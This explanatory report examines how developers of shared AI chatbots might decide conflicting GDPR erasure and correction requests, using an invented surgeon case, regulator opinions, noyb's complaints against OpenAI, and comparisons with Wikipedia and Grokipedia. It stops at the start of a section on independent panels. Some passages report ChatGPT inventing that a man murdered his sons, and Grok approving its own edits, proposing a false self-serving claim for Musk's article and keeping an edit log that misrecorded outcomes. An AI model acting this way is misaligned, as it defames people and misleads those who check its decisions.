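# Deciding conflicting requests to delete or correct what a shared AI model says

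## Why one person's request can change everyone's answers

A shared model is an AI model that answers many people from one set of weights, or through one service. Weights are the numbers, usually billions, that a developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on shared models. People who find something private, damaging or wrong in a chatbot's answers sometimes ask the developer to delete or correct it. If the developer changes the model in response, the answer changes for everyone who asks about the same thing, and answers to other questions sometimes change too.

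There is little settled practice for handling conflicting requests of this kind, but some related experience is useful. European courts and regulators have spent more than a decade deciding when people can have information about themselves removed from search results. The volunteers who run Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata argue over shared text every day. Researchers have also run many experiments on changing the statements a language model produces.

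In an invented case, a medical board reprimanded a surgeon named Anna Keller in 2012. She has practised without complaint since, but when a prospective patient asks a popular chatbot about her, it mentions the reprimand in the second sentence of its answer. She asks the developer to delete the reprimand from the model. A patients' group objects that people choosing a surgeon ought to be able to find it, and says the year was 2014, not 2012. Another Anna Keller, a novelist, wants readers who ask about her books to keep getting proper answers, whatever the company decides about the surgeon.

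### Four places an answer can come from

The answer the patient reads depends on more than the model. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (the HmbBfDI), describes a chatbot as a system of several parts. Software may first add material to the user's question from a database or an internet search. The model then processes the expanded question, and filters usually check the raw output before the user sees it. Many services also keep a memory of each user. So the added material, the model, the filters and the memory can each affect whether the patient learns of the reprimand.

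All users share the same weights. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) described a simple network as layers of nodes joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts those weights until the network usually produces the right output for an input. The weights contain no entry for Anna Keller that an engineer could open and amend. The developer also cannot tell what the model will say about her by looking at the training data. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Models in the dark* that a model may fail to memorise something in its training data, and may also produce statements that appear nowhere in that data. The year 2012 could come from a newspaper report or have no source.

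Retrieval means looking up documents when a user asks a question and answering from them. If the chatbot searches the public web, every user draws on roughly the same pages, so a correction to a page that many searches return will show up in many people's answers. If a hospital connects the same model to its own staff files, only its staff get answers from those files.

An output filter is a rule outside the model's weights that blocks or alters certain answers. The operator can apply it to all users, one country or one product. Filters are quick to add and easy to remove, but a crude one blocks too much. A rule that blocks any answer containing "Anna Keller" would stop the chatbot from mentioning the reprimand, but also from discussing the novelist's books.

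A user's stored memory is a set of notes about that user that the service keeps between conversations and adds to the user's later questions. It is the only one of the four that is private by default. If the surgeon tells the chatbot never to bring up the reprimand and the service saves this, the answers she receives change. The problem appears to be gone when she checks from her own account, but every prospective patient still gets the old answer.

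Private material can become shared. Grasshoff and colleagues note that some services reuse users' inputs and the resulting outputs for further training, so what one person typed can end up affecting the weights everybody uses. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been engaging with several global technology companies over AI agents, other personalised tools and related model training.

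### Four kinds of demand

The surgeon wants erasure, the deletion of true personal data about her. She does not dispute that the board reprimanded her, but she objects that the chatbot still mentions it.

If the chatbot had told the patient that the board struck the doctor off, the doctor would be asking for rectification, the correction of false personal data. Rectification and erasure require different evidence. A request for rectification depends on what happened, and a document from the medical board may be enough to decide it. A request for erasure can succeed even when everyone agrees on the facts, because the dispute is over whether other people should still be able to find them.

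Other requests concern facts about the world at large, such as the height of a bridge, the date of a treaty or the side effects of a drug. No individual has a special claim over such facts, and anyone may point out a mistake. The patients' group's request belongs here, even though the date of the reprimand is information about a particular person, Dr Keller. If she asked for the year to be corrected, she would be exercising a legal right over her own data, whereas the group, asking for the same change, is in the position of any reader who has spotted an error.

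Few people who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath an answer think they are asking to change other people's answers. Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023), in *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe how developers use human feedback in training. In outline, the developer collects human judgements of answers, trains a reward function to predict those judgements, and then adjusts the model's weights so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. When a company feeds button presses into this process, a thumbs-down has a very small influence on how the model behaves for everyone. The button doesn't record the reason for the press. A reader who dislikes the answer about Dr Keller may object to the year, the tone, the length or the mention of the reprimand.

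The novelist is an affected user, meaning the answers she gets would change if the developer granted somebody else's request. She has not asked for any deletion or correction herself. But if the chatbot began to attribute the reprimand to her, she would have a strong claim to rectification of her own.

### What Articles 16 and 17 provide

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers two of these four demands. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and it places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

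Under Article 16, a person can require the controller to correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay, and to complete incomplete data. Under Article 17, a person can require the controller to erase personal data about them without undue delay if one of six grounds applies and no exception does, such as the one for freedom of expression and information. Zhang and colleagues put the usual limit for a response at one month, with two more for complex or multiple requests. Article 19 requires the controller to tell anyone it has passed the data to about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it.

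Neither article gives the patients' group or the novelist a role in the surgeon's request. The controller has to weigh the public's interest in the information, but it usually hears from only one side.

The right to erasure grew out of a dispute about a search engine. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to stop showing certain results for searches on a Spanish man's name, Mario Costeja González. Google could do this because a search engine keeps an index of pages, and it can drop a link from the results for a name while the page itself stays online. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a language model, which learns to predict the next word and has no list of links to remove.

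### Whether the weights contain personal data

Articles 16 and 17 apply only to personal data, so they apply to a file of weights only if it contains some. In July 2024 the HmbBfDI concluded that the weights of a large language model do not contain personal data.

The authority's main argument starts from how a language model handles text. Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, fragments that are mostly shorter than a word. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model converts these fragments into numbers and learns how they tend to follow one another in different contexts. The Court of Justice had found personal data in items such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. The authority reasoned that each of these identifies a particular person or something belonging to them, while a fragment like "ller" does not. In its view, the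 learned relations between fragments don't either, because they reflect patterns in the language rather than facts about a woman called Mia Müller. The authority also rejected a comparison with encryption, because anyone with the key can recover encrypted text in full, but no key can restore a training set from a model.

One difficulty was that researchers had induced models to reproduce passages of their training data, including personal details. The HmbBfDI replied that a matching output might be a coincidence, and that checking it requires the original training data, which outsiders seldom have. It also argued that the attacks take skill and money and that some may be illegal in Germany, whereas under the Court's case law a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and does not demand disproportionate effort. The authority therefore held that merely storing a model is not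 processing of personal data, and that people can direct requests for access, correction and erasure at a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not at the model inside it. Denmark's authority had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

The EDPB took a different view that December, in reply to questions from the Irish regulator. It found that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, and that this information can still relate to a person despite its unfamiliar form. A developer can still show that its model is anonymous. To do so, it must show that someone using all the means they might reasonably use would be very unlikely either to extract personal data about people in the training set or to obtain it through ordinary queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators are to judge this model by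 model. The Board ruled out anonymity altogether for a model designed to supply personal data from its training set when a user asks about a specific person.

The EDPB has the better argument on the narrow question of storage. The point about tokens would also imply that a text file contains no personal data, since none of its letters is about anybody. The test is whether the fragments come back in the right order when someone asks. This doesn't always take an attack. Zhang and colleagues found it easy to get memorised personal data out of models, sometimes without asking about the person at all. The Hamburg position is more persuasive for people whom the training data barely mention. The law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position that fits both observations. It argued that a model contains only the small amount of personal data that it memorised because the data occurred often in training,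 and that the prompt gives access to it.

The disagreement affects what would satisfy Dr Keller's request. Both authorities accept that she has rights over what the chatbot tells people about her. If Hamburg is right, a filter that reliably keeps the reprimand out of the answers could meet her request in full. If the EDPB is right and the weights have retained the reprimand, they also contain her personal data, which a filter would not remove. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that filters in general do not correct or erase anything in the model. Changing the weights requires retraining, editing or unlearning, each of which has its own drawbacks.

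Regulators now use the EDPB's view as their working assumption, though it is still some way from settled law. Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, started from it in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). In July 2026 the EDPB adopted two drafts that support it. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) include limits on memorisation among the safeguards a developer can adopt. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cover anonymous data in general and set out three tests, one of which is that nobody can use the data to infer something specific about an individual. According to Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026), a law firm's summary, a generative model can fail that test if queries can make it leak someone's training data. The organisation must then examine the risk more closely, but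 the model does not automatically count as personal data.

The same draft adopts a principle from *EDPS v SRB*, a Court of Justice ruling of September 2025 on data with the names replaced by codes. Whether such data is personal can depend on who holds it and what means they have of identifying people. If the principle applies to weights, the same file might be personal data when the developer holds it and anonymous when someone else does. This would probably not help the operator of a public chatbot, because anyone who can type a question has VISCHER's key. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

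EU law may still change. The European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data, and the EDPB opposed the change (Stephenson Harwood, *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a position that formally leaves the definition as it is. But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that they would let companies train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest", subject to a right to object. The member states and the European Parliament cannot negotiate until Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

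### Wikipedia and Wikidata as a comparison

Data protection law gives little help when two outsiders disagree about a date. Wiki communities have far more experience with such disputes. Volunteers write Wikipedia, an encyclopedia. Wikidata stores facts as short statements, each with a subject, a property and a value, which Wikipedia's language editions and other software can reuse. Almost anyone can edit either site. The software saves each version of a page with the time and the account responsible, so a reader can see in the page history who changed 2012 to 2014. An editor who disagrees can undo, or "revert", the change. If the two keep reverting each other, an administrator, a volunteer given extra powers by other editors, can lock the page or block an account.

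These records are useful because they cover the same basic situation, in which many readers depend on one text, people with opposed interests want it to read differently, and somebody has to decide. They show what each side wanted, what happened and how long the result lasted, in far more detail than any AI company has published about its own corrections.

The similarity ends once somebody makes the change. Wiki software shows the old and new wording side by side, and an editor can undo the edit exactly. Comparing a model's weights before and after a change yields only a long list of altered numbers, so someone has to question both versions to learn what happened to the answers. The developer can restore a saved copy of the old weights, but that discards every other change made since. When a Wikipedia editor deletes the reprimand from the surgeon's article, the novelist's article stays exactly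 as it was, but a developer who alters the weights has to test whether the answers about the novelist have stayed the same.

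## Receiving a request and establishing what the model says

When Dr Keller's request arrives, the developer has to find out who sent it, what she wants changed and how the model currently answers questions about her. The developer should first write down the date, because the GDPR's one-month limit runs from the day of receipt. It also needs to record the model's answers before changing anything. Without that record, it can't show afterwards that it changed the answers about her, or notice that it changed answers about somebody else.

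### How organisations handle erasure requests now

In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how organisations deal with erasure requests. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*, adopted in February 2026, combines their findings. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 responses, 431 of them from public bodies. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year.

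Most organisations either rarely refused requests or refused more than half of them. The authorities that took enforcement action thought the refusals were justified overall, so organisations with high refusal rates may hold a lot of data that an exception covers. But the EDPB warned that extremely high rates may be a sign that an organisation assesses requests unreliably. Some organisations could not say how many requests they had refused.

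The authorities identified seven recurring faults. Seventeen found organisations with no written procedure or an incomplete one. Staff often lacked training, and some did not recognise an erasure request. Thirteen found that organisations told people too little about the right to erasure and how to use it. More than a dozen reported that organisations had trouble with the exceptions. Some publishers, for example, cited freedom of expression with no record of having weighed it against the person's interests. Other organisations did not know how long they could keep data, had no procedure for removing it from back-ups, or anonymised it instead of deleting it, but so weakly that people could still be identified.

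Few of these respondents resemble the operator of a popular chatbot, which can expect far more than ten requests a year. People also now draft complaints with language models, which is largely why contacts with Ireland's Data Protection Commission rose by 45% in 2025 and ran 60% above their 2024 level in early 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*. Two good practices that the EDPB collected would suit a chatbot operator well. Some organisations acknowledge each request and give an expected reply date, and some send their own staff fake requests to test whether they follow the procedure.

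### Who is asking, and for what

The law doesn't allow an organisation to ask every requester for a passport. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, explains that an organisation may demand proof only if it has reasonable doubts that the data belong to the requester, and may not use what the requester supplies for any other purpose. In Dr Keller's case, the harder task is telling her apart from the novelist. The CNIL advises developers to anticipate shared names and to tell people in advance which extra details would help. Her speciality, her hospital and the name of the medical board would probably be enough.

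The developer should next check standing, meaning whether the person is entitled to make the demand. Dr Keller is entitled to make hers, and she can act through a representative. The patients' group has no legal claim, so the developer should log its message about the year as an error report, which has no statutory deadline. The developer should also link the two files, because both concern the same sentence. If separate teams handle them, one may correct the year of a reprimand that the other is about to remove.

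People seldom phrase their requests in legal terms. "Delete me from your AI" could mean closing an account, wiping stored chats, taking web pages out of the training data or stopping the chatbot from mentioning someone. The EDPB found that some organisations treated an erasure request as fulfilled once they had closed the account, though they kept personal data in their internal systems. The CNIL recommends that developers tell the requester how they have interpreted the request, and in particular whether they are acting on the training data or on the model. Deleting an article about the reprimand from the training data does not change a model already trained on it.

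The developer also has to check that the request has come to the right organisation. The CNIL points out that a person may blame the model for something that came from a web search or a connected database. If a hospital has connected its own files to the chatbot and the reprimand comes from those files, Dr Keller has to send the request to the hospital.

### Documents and reasons

The request form has to let Dr Keller attach two kinds of evidence. A copy of the board's decision would show whether the reprimand dates from 2012 or 2014. She may also want to add evidence of her record since then, because the date alone would not determine whether the chatbot should still mention the reprimand.

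In October 2026 a court in Milan ordered Google to accept such documents from people who ask for delisting, the removal of a page from the results of searches for their name. Members of Algopolio, an Italian digital rights association, had brought a collective action against three Google companies. *Diritto all'oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura* (D'Enrico, 2026) reports that Google must also explain each refusal in terms that the person can understand and that relate to their case. The court set a deadline of 15 November and a penalty of 20,000 euros for each day of delay. *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* (Telecompaper) reports that the court considered Google's standardised, automated replies insufficient to satisfy Article 17 or Article 21, the right to object.

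Google announced that it would appeal. A spokesperson quoted in Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) said that dedicated teams examine every case meticulously in a rigorous and fair process. There appears to be no public account of what happened at the deadline. Coraggio (2026), in *Puoi davvero cancellare il tuo passato da Internet?*, summarised the judgment on 30 November without mentioning compliance, a penalty or a suspension. A twenty-day delay would cost Google 400,000 euros, which is little for a company of its size.

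The judgment concerns a search engine, and an appeal court may overturn it. But Article 17 also applies to chatbot operators, and an operator that answers erasure requests with form letters could face the same objection.

### Finding one person in the weights

Searching the training data for "Anna Keller" is a sensible start, but it can't show what the model has learned, for the reasons in the previous section. Grasshoff and colleagues attribute a model's failure to memorise something to limited capacity and to chance, since training software samples and orders the data at random. They also warn that a correction or erasure method that works on one model may not work on another trained on the same data. The developer therefore has to test the model that people are using, and test again when it releases a new one.

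The weights are hard to search because training changes them slightly an enormous number of times, and the changes from different documents accumulate in the same numbers. The CNIL describes each piece of data's contribution as diffuse and notes that methods of tracing it are still being researched.

Developers can measure memorisation in general. In one kind of audit, they plant "canaries", random pairs of information such as an invented name and telephone number, in the training data and later check whether the model leaks them. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that only someone who controls the training can do this, and that the result describes the model's overall tendency to leak. It doesn't show whether the model has memorised anything about Dr Keller.

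So the CNIL suggests testing the model with prompts instead. A developer can ask the requester for the prompts that she believes expose her data. It should also have its own procedure, such as running a list of carefully chosen prompts for each case. One technique is to give the model the start of a biography or news article and see whether it completes the passage. If the developer finds memorised data, it should confirm this to her and, if she has asked for a copy, give her examples of the outputs. If it finds none but can't rule memorisation out, the CNIL recommends that it tell her so.

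A matching answer may still be a hallucination, a plausible statement that the model put together from patterns in other data. Whether it is one affects the later choice of remedy, but a patient who reads that the board struck Dr Keller off is misled either way.

Article 11 of the GDPR frees an organisation from collecting extra information purely to identify someone, and Article 12(2) lets it decline a request if it shows that it cannot identify the requester. The CNIL accepts that a model's developer may be able to show this unless the person's presence in the model is obvious. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that this argument becomes a "dangerous loophole" if regulators interpret it too broadly, since a developer could use it to refuse almost anyone.

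They shorten the CNIL's key sentence when they quote it, however, and the full version is narrower. It concerns the difficulty of finding *all* the data a model has memorised about someone who has supplied no further information. The CNIL also expects developers to invite people to supply that information where possible. A developer can hardly claim that it cannot find Dr Keller's data when she has enclosed the question she typed and the answer she got. The loophole is more serious for people who suspect that a model has memorised their data but don't know which question would reveal it. Making developers search harder on their behalf also carries a risk. Grasshoff and colleagues note that any attack on a model to extract data may expose other people's data.

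### How many times to ask

A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, favouring the more likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose 2% of its answers about Dr Keller include the false claim that the board struck her off. An employee who asks once has a 98% chance of missing the claim, and one who asks ten times still has an 82% chance.

If the claim appears in a proportion *p* of answers, the chance that one answer lacks it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent answers all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the claim at least once, the developer needs this figure to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the number of prompts:

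n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For *p* = 0.02 this is −2.996 divided by −0.0202, or about 148.3, so the developer needs 149 prompts.

| Share of answers containing the claim | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If none of 149 answers contains a false claim, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of the model's answers do. The rate could still be above zero, and a claim that appears in 1% of answers would reach about 100 people if 10,000 asked.

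The formula assumes that the answers are independent, so each prompt needs a fresh conversation with user memory switched off. Otherwise, an earlier answer may influence a later one. Repeating "Who is Dr Anna Keller?" 149 times measures the rate for that question only, and a patient who asks "Has Dr Keller ever been in trouble?" may get the false claim far more often. It is better to draw the prompts at random from the kinds of question people ask, in the languages they use.

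Finding the claim once shows that the problem exists but gives a poor estimate of how common it is. Three false answers out of 149 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%. A developer will need many more prompts to show later that a correction halved the rate.

It should run the test with web search on, to see what patients see, and again with search and output filters off, to see what comes from the weights. The record of each answer should include the prompt, the date, the model version, and the search and filter settings.

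### Other users and the deadline

The same session is a good time to list the people who might get different answers if the model changes. In this case, they include prospective patients, the novelist's readers and anyone asking about the medical board. The developer should save some of the model's current answers to their questions, because it can't easily recreate them after altering the model and withdrawing the old version.

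If the developer can't respond within the month and needs the two-month extension, it has to tell the requester, which the EDPB found some organisations fail to do. The CNIL lets developers handle several requests in one retraining. If the next retraining is too far off, the CNIL suggests using a filter until then. It also accepts that the cost of retraining a large model can justify refusing a public figure's request to be erased from it. A developer that refuses a request must give its reasons and mention the right to complain to a regulator or go to court.

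When an organisation needs time to decide, the EDPB suggests that it restrict its use of the data under Article 18. For a chatbot, this would probably mean withholding the reprimand from all users during the investigation, so even a temporary restriction would affect people other than the requester.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has taken two such disputes to regulators, the first over a date of birth. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the unnamed public figure in that complaint. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date instead of telling users that it lacked the information. When he asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, it refused, saying that it could not correct the data. It could block data on prompts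 containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. It also did not disclose what data it held about him, where they came from or who had received them.

On 29 April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority, asking it to investigate, to make OpenAI answer the access request and to impose a fine. The authority tried to settle the matter in May. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, OpenAI sent Schrems a reply to the access request in June, which noyb considered incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not for Austria alone. The last entry is from January 2025, when the Irish commission passed the case to a complaint-handling unit. noyb still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

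The second complaint was about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was in August 2024 (Silicon UK, *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*). ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. According to noyb's complaint (2025), nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But he does have three sons and comes from Trondheim, where the answer placed the murders, and the gap it gave between the boys' ages was close to the real one. When he wrote to OpenAI, he got a template reply.

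In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it gave accurate results about Holmen. noyb also sought a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models.

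ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb attributes this to the addition of web search and argues that the false data may still be in the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from ordinary use whether it is, because an answer built from search results reveals little about the model's weights. Questioning the old and new models repeatedly with search switched off would have produced better evidence for either side, but OpenAI has not published such a test.

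In its complaint, noyb had tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handled sales and that the real decisions were made in the United States. The Irish commission still took over as lead authority. The last entry in noyb's log is an update from the commission on 30 June 2025, and the case was still pending in early 2026.

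## Choosing who decides

Someone has to rule on the three messages about Anna Keller. Under the GDPR, the developer makes the first decision on Dr Keller's request, and the patients' group and the novelist have no part in it. Critics dispute whether a company should make that decision.

### The person concerned

Dr Keller knows her own career better than any employee of an AI company, and she suffers most if the chatbot gets it wrong. noyb comes closest to arguing that she should decide, at least where the chatbot's statement is false. It notes that EU law has required personal data to be accurate since 1995. When OpenAI replied that it could not correct Max Schrems's date of birth, noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf answered that "the technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around". De Graaf argues that a company must not use a system to generate data about individuals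 unless the results are accurate and transparent.

This argument is hard to fault in the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT described as a murderer. He knew he had killed nobody, and no reader had any use for the claim. It is weaker for the reprimand, which is true and which Dr Keller would prefer patients not to hear about. noyb doesn't ask for people to judge their own cases either, since it took both its complaints to regulators. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, also separate what people demand from what they are entitled to, and accept that some demands will be unsubstantiated.

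Their paper offers a better reason to consult her. A model may never have learned a fact, may have forgotten it exactly as if it had never learned it, may have forgotten it imperfectly, or may still hold it but not act on it. Dr Keller might be content if the chatbot stopped mentioning the reprimand, while someone hiding from a violent former partner might want an address completely removed from the weights. The requester is usually the best judge of which outcome would end the harm.

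If Dr Keller had the final word, the patients' group and the novelist would have no say. The developer would pay for the change, and a bad decision would harm patients. Patients would seldom find out, because someone who had never heard of the reprimand would not know to complain that it was missing.

### The developer

Google has been deciding requests of this kind since 2014. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the company reviews each request manually and considers the person's rights and the public's interest in the page. It may ask for more information, and it briefly explains any refusal. It refused a politician's request to delist 11 pages about an allegedly illegal professional practice, because of the politician's current public role. It agreed to delist a 2003 article about a family's living conditions, because so much time had passed and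 the public had no interest in it. Staff who handle thousands of such cases gain experience that a court hearing a few dozen does not. A chatbot's developer also has the advantage of being able to test the model.

Google's figures don't support the worry that a company left to decide these requests will remove whatever people ask it to, just to avoid a fight. By early 2018 it had received 655,429 requests covering 2.4 million web addresses, Business Insider reported. It had delisted 901,656 of those addresses, or about 38%, although it had not yet decided every case. The figures don't show whether it refused the right ones. Outsiders also depend heavily on Google to learn how it handles requests. Even the findings of *Five years of the right to be forgotten*, a research paper on delisting, went into the company's own transparency report.

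Techlicious, a consumer technology site, reported a second concern, that paralegals at a private company make the final decision instead of a judge. Google replies that a requester it refuses can ask a data protection authority to review the decision. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* adds that the company notifies the owner of a delisted page where possible. But readers who would have wanted the page are not notified and cannot appeal. A chatbot's readers are even worse off, because a statement that comes from the model's weights may have no publisher to object on their behalf.

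The process also favours people who know how to use it. Search Engine Land's *Law and reputation firms generate 21% of Right to Be Forgotten delistings* reported from Google's data that the 1,000 most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, accounted for 14.6% of requests and 20.8% of delistings. This doesn't prove that professionals win more often, since one request can list many pages.

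OpenAI also takes requests directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form* describes the form as a way to limit the damage from false claims, but not a solution to the underlying problem. A developer pays for its own reviews and repairs, so it has a reason to prefer the cheapest response to a request. A regulator might have asked whether OpenAI should build a filter that blocks only Schrems's date of birth.

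### Regulators and courts

A regulator or court has no product to protect, and it can order a company to disclose evidence and change its conduct. noyb wanted the Austrian authority to use these powers, though it called the authorities' earlier efforts fruitless. Italy's authority restricted ChatGPT's processing of personal data in March 2023, partly because of inaccurate answers, and the EDPB set up a task force a few weeks later. A year later, OpenAI still could not correct a wrong birthday, and noyb's complaint has also moved slowly.

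Slowness matters less when one ruling settles many later cases. The Court of Justice decided a single dispute in 2014, and Google then applied the ruling to hundreds of thousands of requests. Regulators can also intervene without issuing a ruling. The Austrian authority once asked Google to delist 12 pages on behalf of someone who had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over prohibited nationalist lyrics on a fraternity invitation. Google agreed because the person had been a student with no political activity.

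The patients' group would get little help from a data protection authority, because the data are not about its members. Taxpayers fund the authority, and an appeal court can correct its mistakes, often years later. Several courts may also have jurisdiction over a shared model. Google's *Right to be Forgotten Overview* lists related rights in Turkey, Serbia and Quebec, so judges in different countries could give opposite orders about the same weights.

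Even a clear order leaves the developer much to decide. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, point out that regulators, business customers and ordinary users mostly have no access to the training data. They can only describe the knowledge they want removed, and it is unclear exactly what such descriptions cover. For example, a request to forget a public figure doesn't specify whether the model should also forget what that person did. If a court ordered the developer to delete Dr Keller's reprimand, an engineer would still have to decide whether the model may include her in a list of surgeons whom the board disciplined in 2012.

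### Editors and other users

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, leaves almost all editorial decisions to volunteers. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compares the result with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that an AI system writes and edits, and points out that readers can see where Wikipedia's editors disagreed. Nobody has to trust a company's account of its own decisions, and editors can easily undo a wrong decision.

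The editors are volunteers who choose what to work on. In November 2025, the Wikipedia pages that attracted the largest share of editors in Hadad and colleagues' sample were mostly about people and events in the news, such as the death of Dick Cheney and Zohran Mamdani's rise to public office. A surgeon with one old reprimand would not attract that many editors, and an error about her could go unnoticed for years.

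She would also have trouble correcting it herself. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, thinks his Wikipedia article dwells on trivia and omits criticism of his work. He explains in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) that he has left it alone because Wikipedia's conflict of interest policy prohibits people from editing their own biographies. The policy protects readers from flattering autobiographies. People can still raise errors on an article's discussion page, but other editors decide whether to act on them.

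Newcomers in general do less well. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users earn a reputation score and can suggest edits to other people's posts. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) found that reviewers accepted 66% of suggestions from users with a score of 200 or less, and 94% from users with scores between 1,201 and 1,400. The rate then dipped to 89% before reaching 100% in a small group with the highest scores. Of the features the study examined, a user's past acceptance rate was the most strongly associated with whether an edit was accepted. Newcomers may suggest worse edits, so the gap doesn't prove prejudice. But Dr Keller would have no record of past edits, and would care about only one edit.

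### An AI system

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. Its model, Grok, wrote the articles, adapting many of them from Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that readers can't edit an article directly and can only suggest corrections. A reader marks a passage and proposes a change, Grok accepts or rejects it with an explanation, and a public log shows the outcome.

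An AI reviewer decides requests far faster than any human arrangement could. Hadad and colleagues report that 4,506 people proposed 13,116 edits to Grokipedia in the first four weeks. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that the median suggestion in the early months got a decision in about three minutes, and that Grok approved 76.5% of factual edits before the system stalled in April 2026. An operator can run such a system at very little cost per request. Dr Keller would have an answer, with reasons, within minutes.

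These figures don't show how often Grok ruled correctly, and the articles it publishes give reason to doubt its rulings. Adair found an article that merged his life with that of another Bill Adair, a baseball player and manager who died in 2002. According to the article, he spent 19 seasons in minor league baseball before winning a Pulitzer Prize. He counted 32 errors in a second article, which was about him alone. Both were labeled "fact-checked by Grok". The novelist has good reason to fear similar errors. Grok also relies on weaker sources than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found that Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted or classed as generally unreliable.

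By February 2026, Grok was submitting more than three quarters of the suggestions it judged and accepting about two thirds of its own, compared with 70% of those from humans, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It once proposed adding a dispute between the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a television host to her article, then rejected the idea as too minor. On 31 January, a day after the release of documents about Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times, Grok suggested writing in Musk's article that the Epstein files had never mentioned him. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, called Grokipedia "one person's encyclopedia project", and it is unclear how far Musk can influence Grok's decisions.

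DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages and found no decisions on suggested edits after late April 2026. When they wrote in August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including several reporting SpaceX's stock market listing in June. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

The log had become unreliable too. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, many suggestions no longer matched a passage in the new text, and the system changed the label on edits it had once accepted to "rejected". Nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales were now marked as rejected, although the article appeared to include them. Anyone who later used the log to check whether Grok had treated a requester fairly would have been misled.

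By 30 September Grok was processing suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about Adair's baseball career, but it would not have prevented the five-month halt, because xAI controls whether the reviewing system runs. During those months, people with false biographies on the site had nobody there to appeal to, and other chatbots could repeat the errors. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis from March 2026 that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. When an AI system makes the decisions, the developer is still in charge but has far fewer staff who might notice that something has gone wrong.

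### An independent panel

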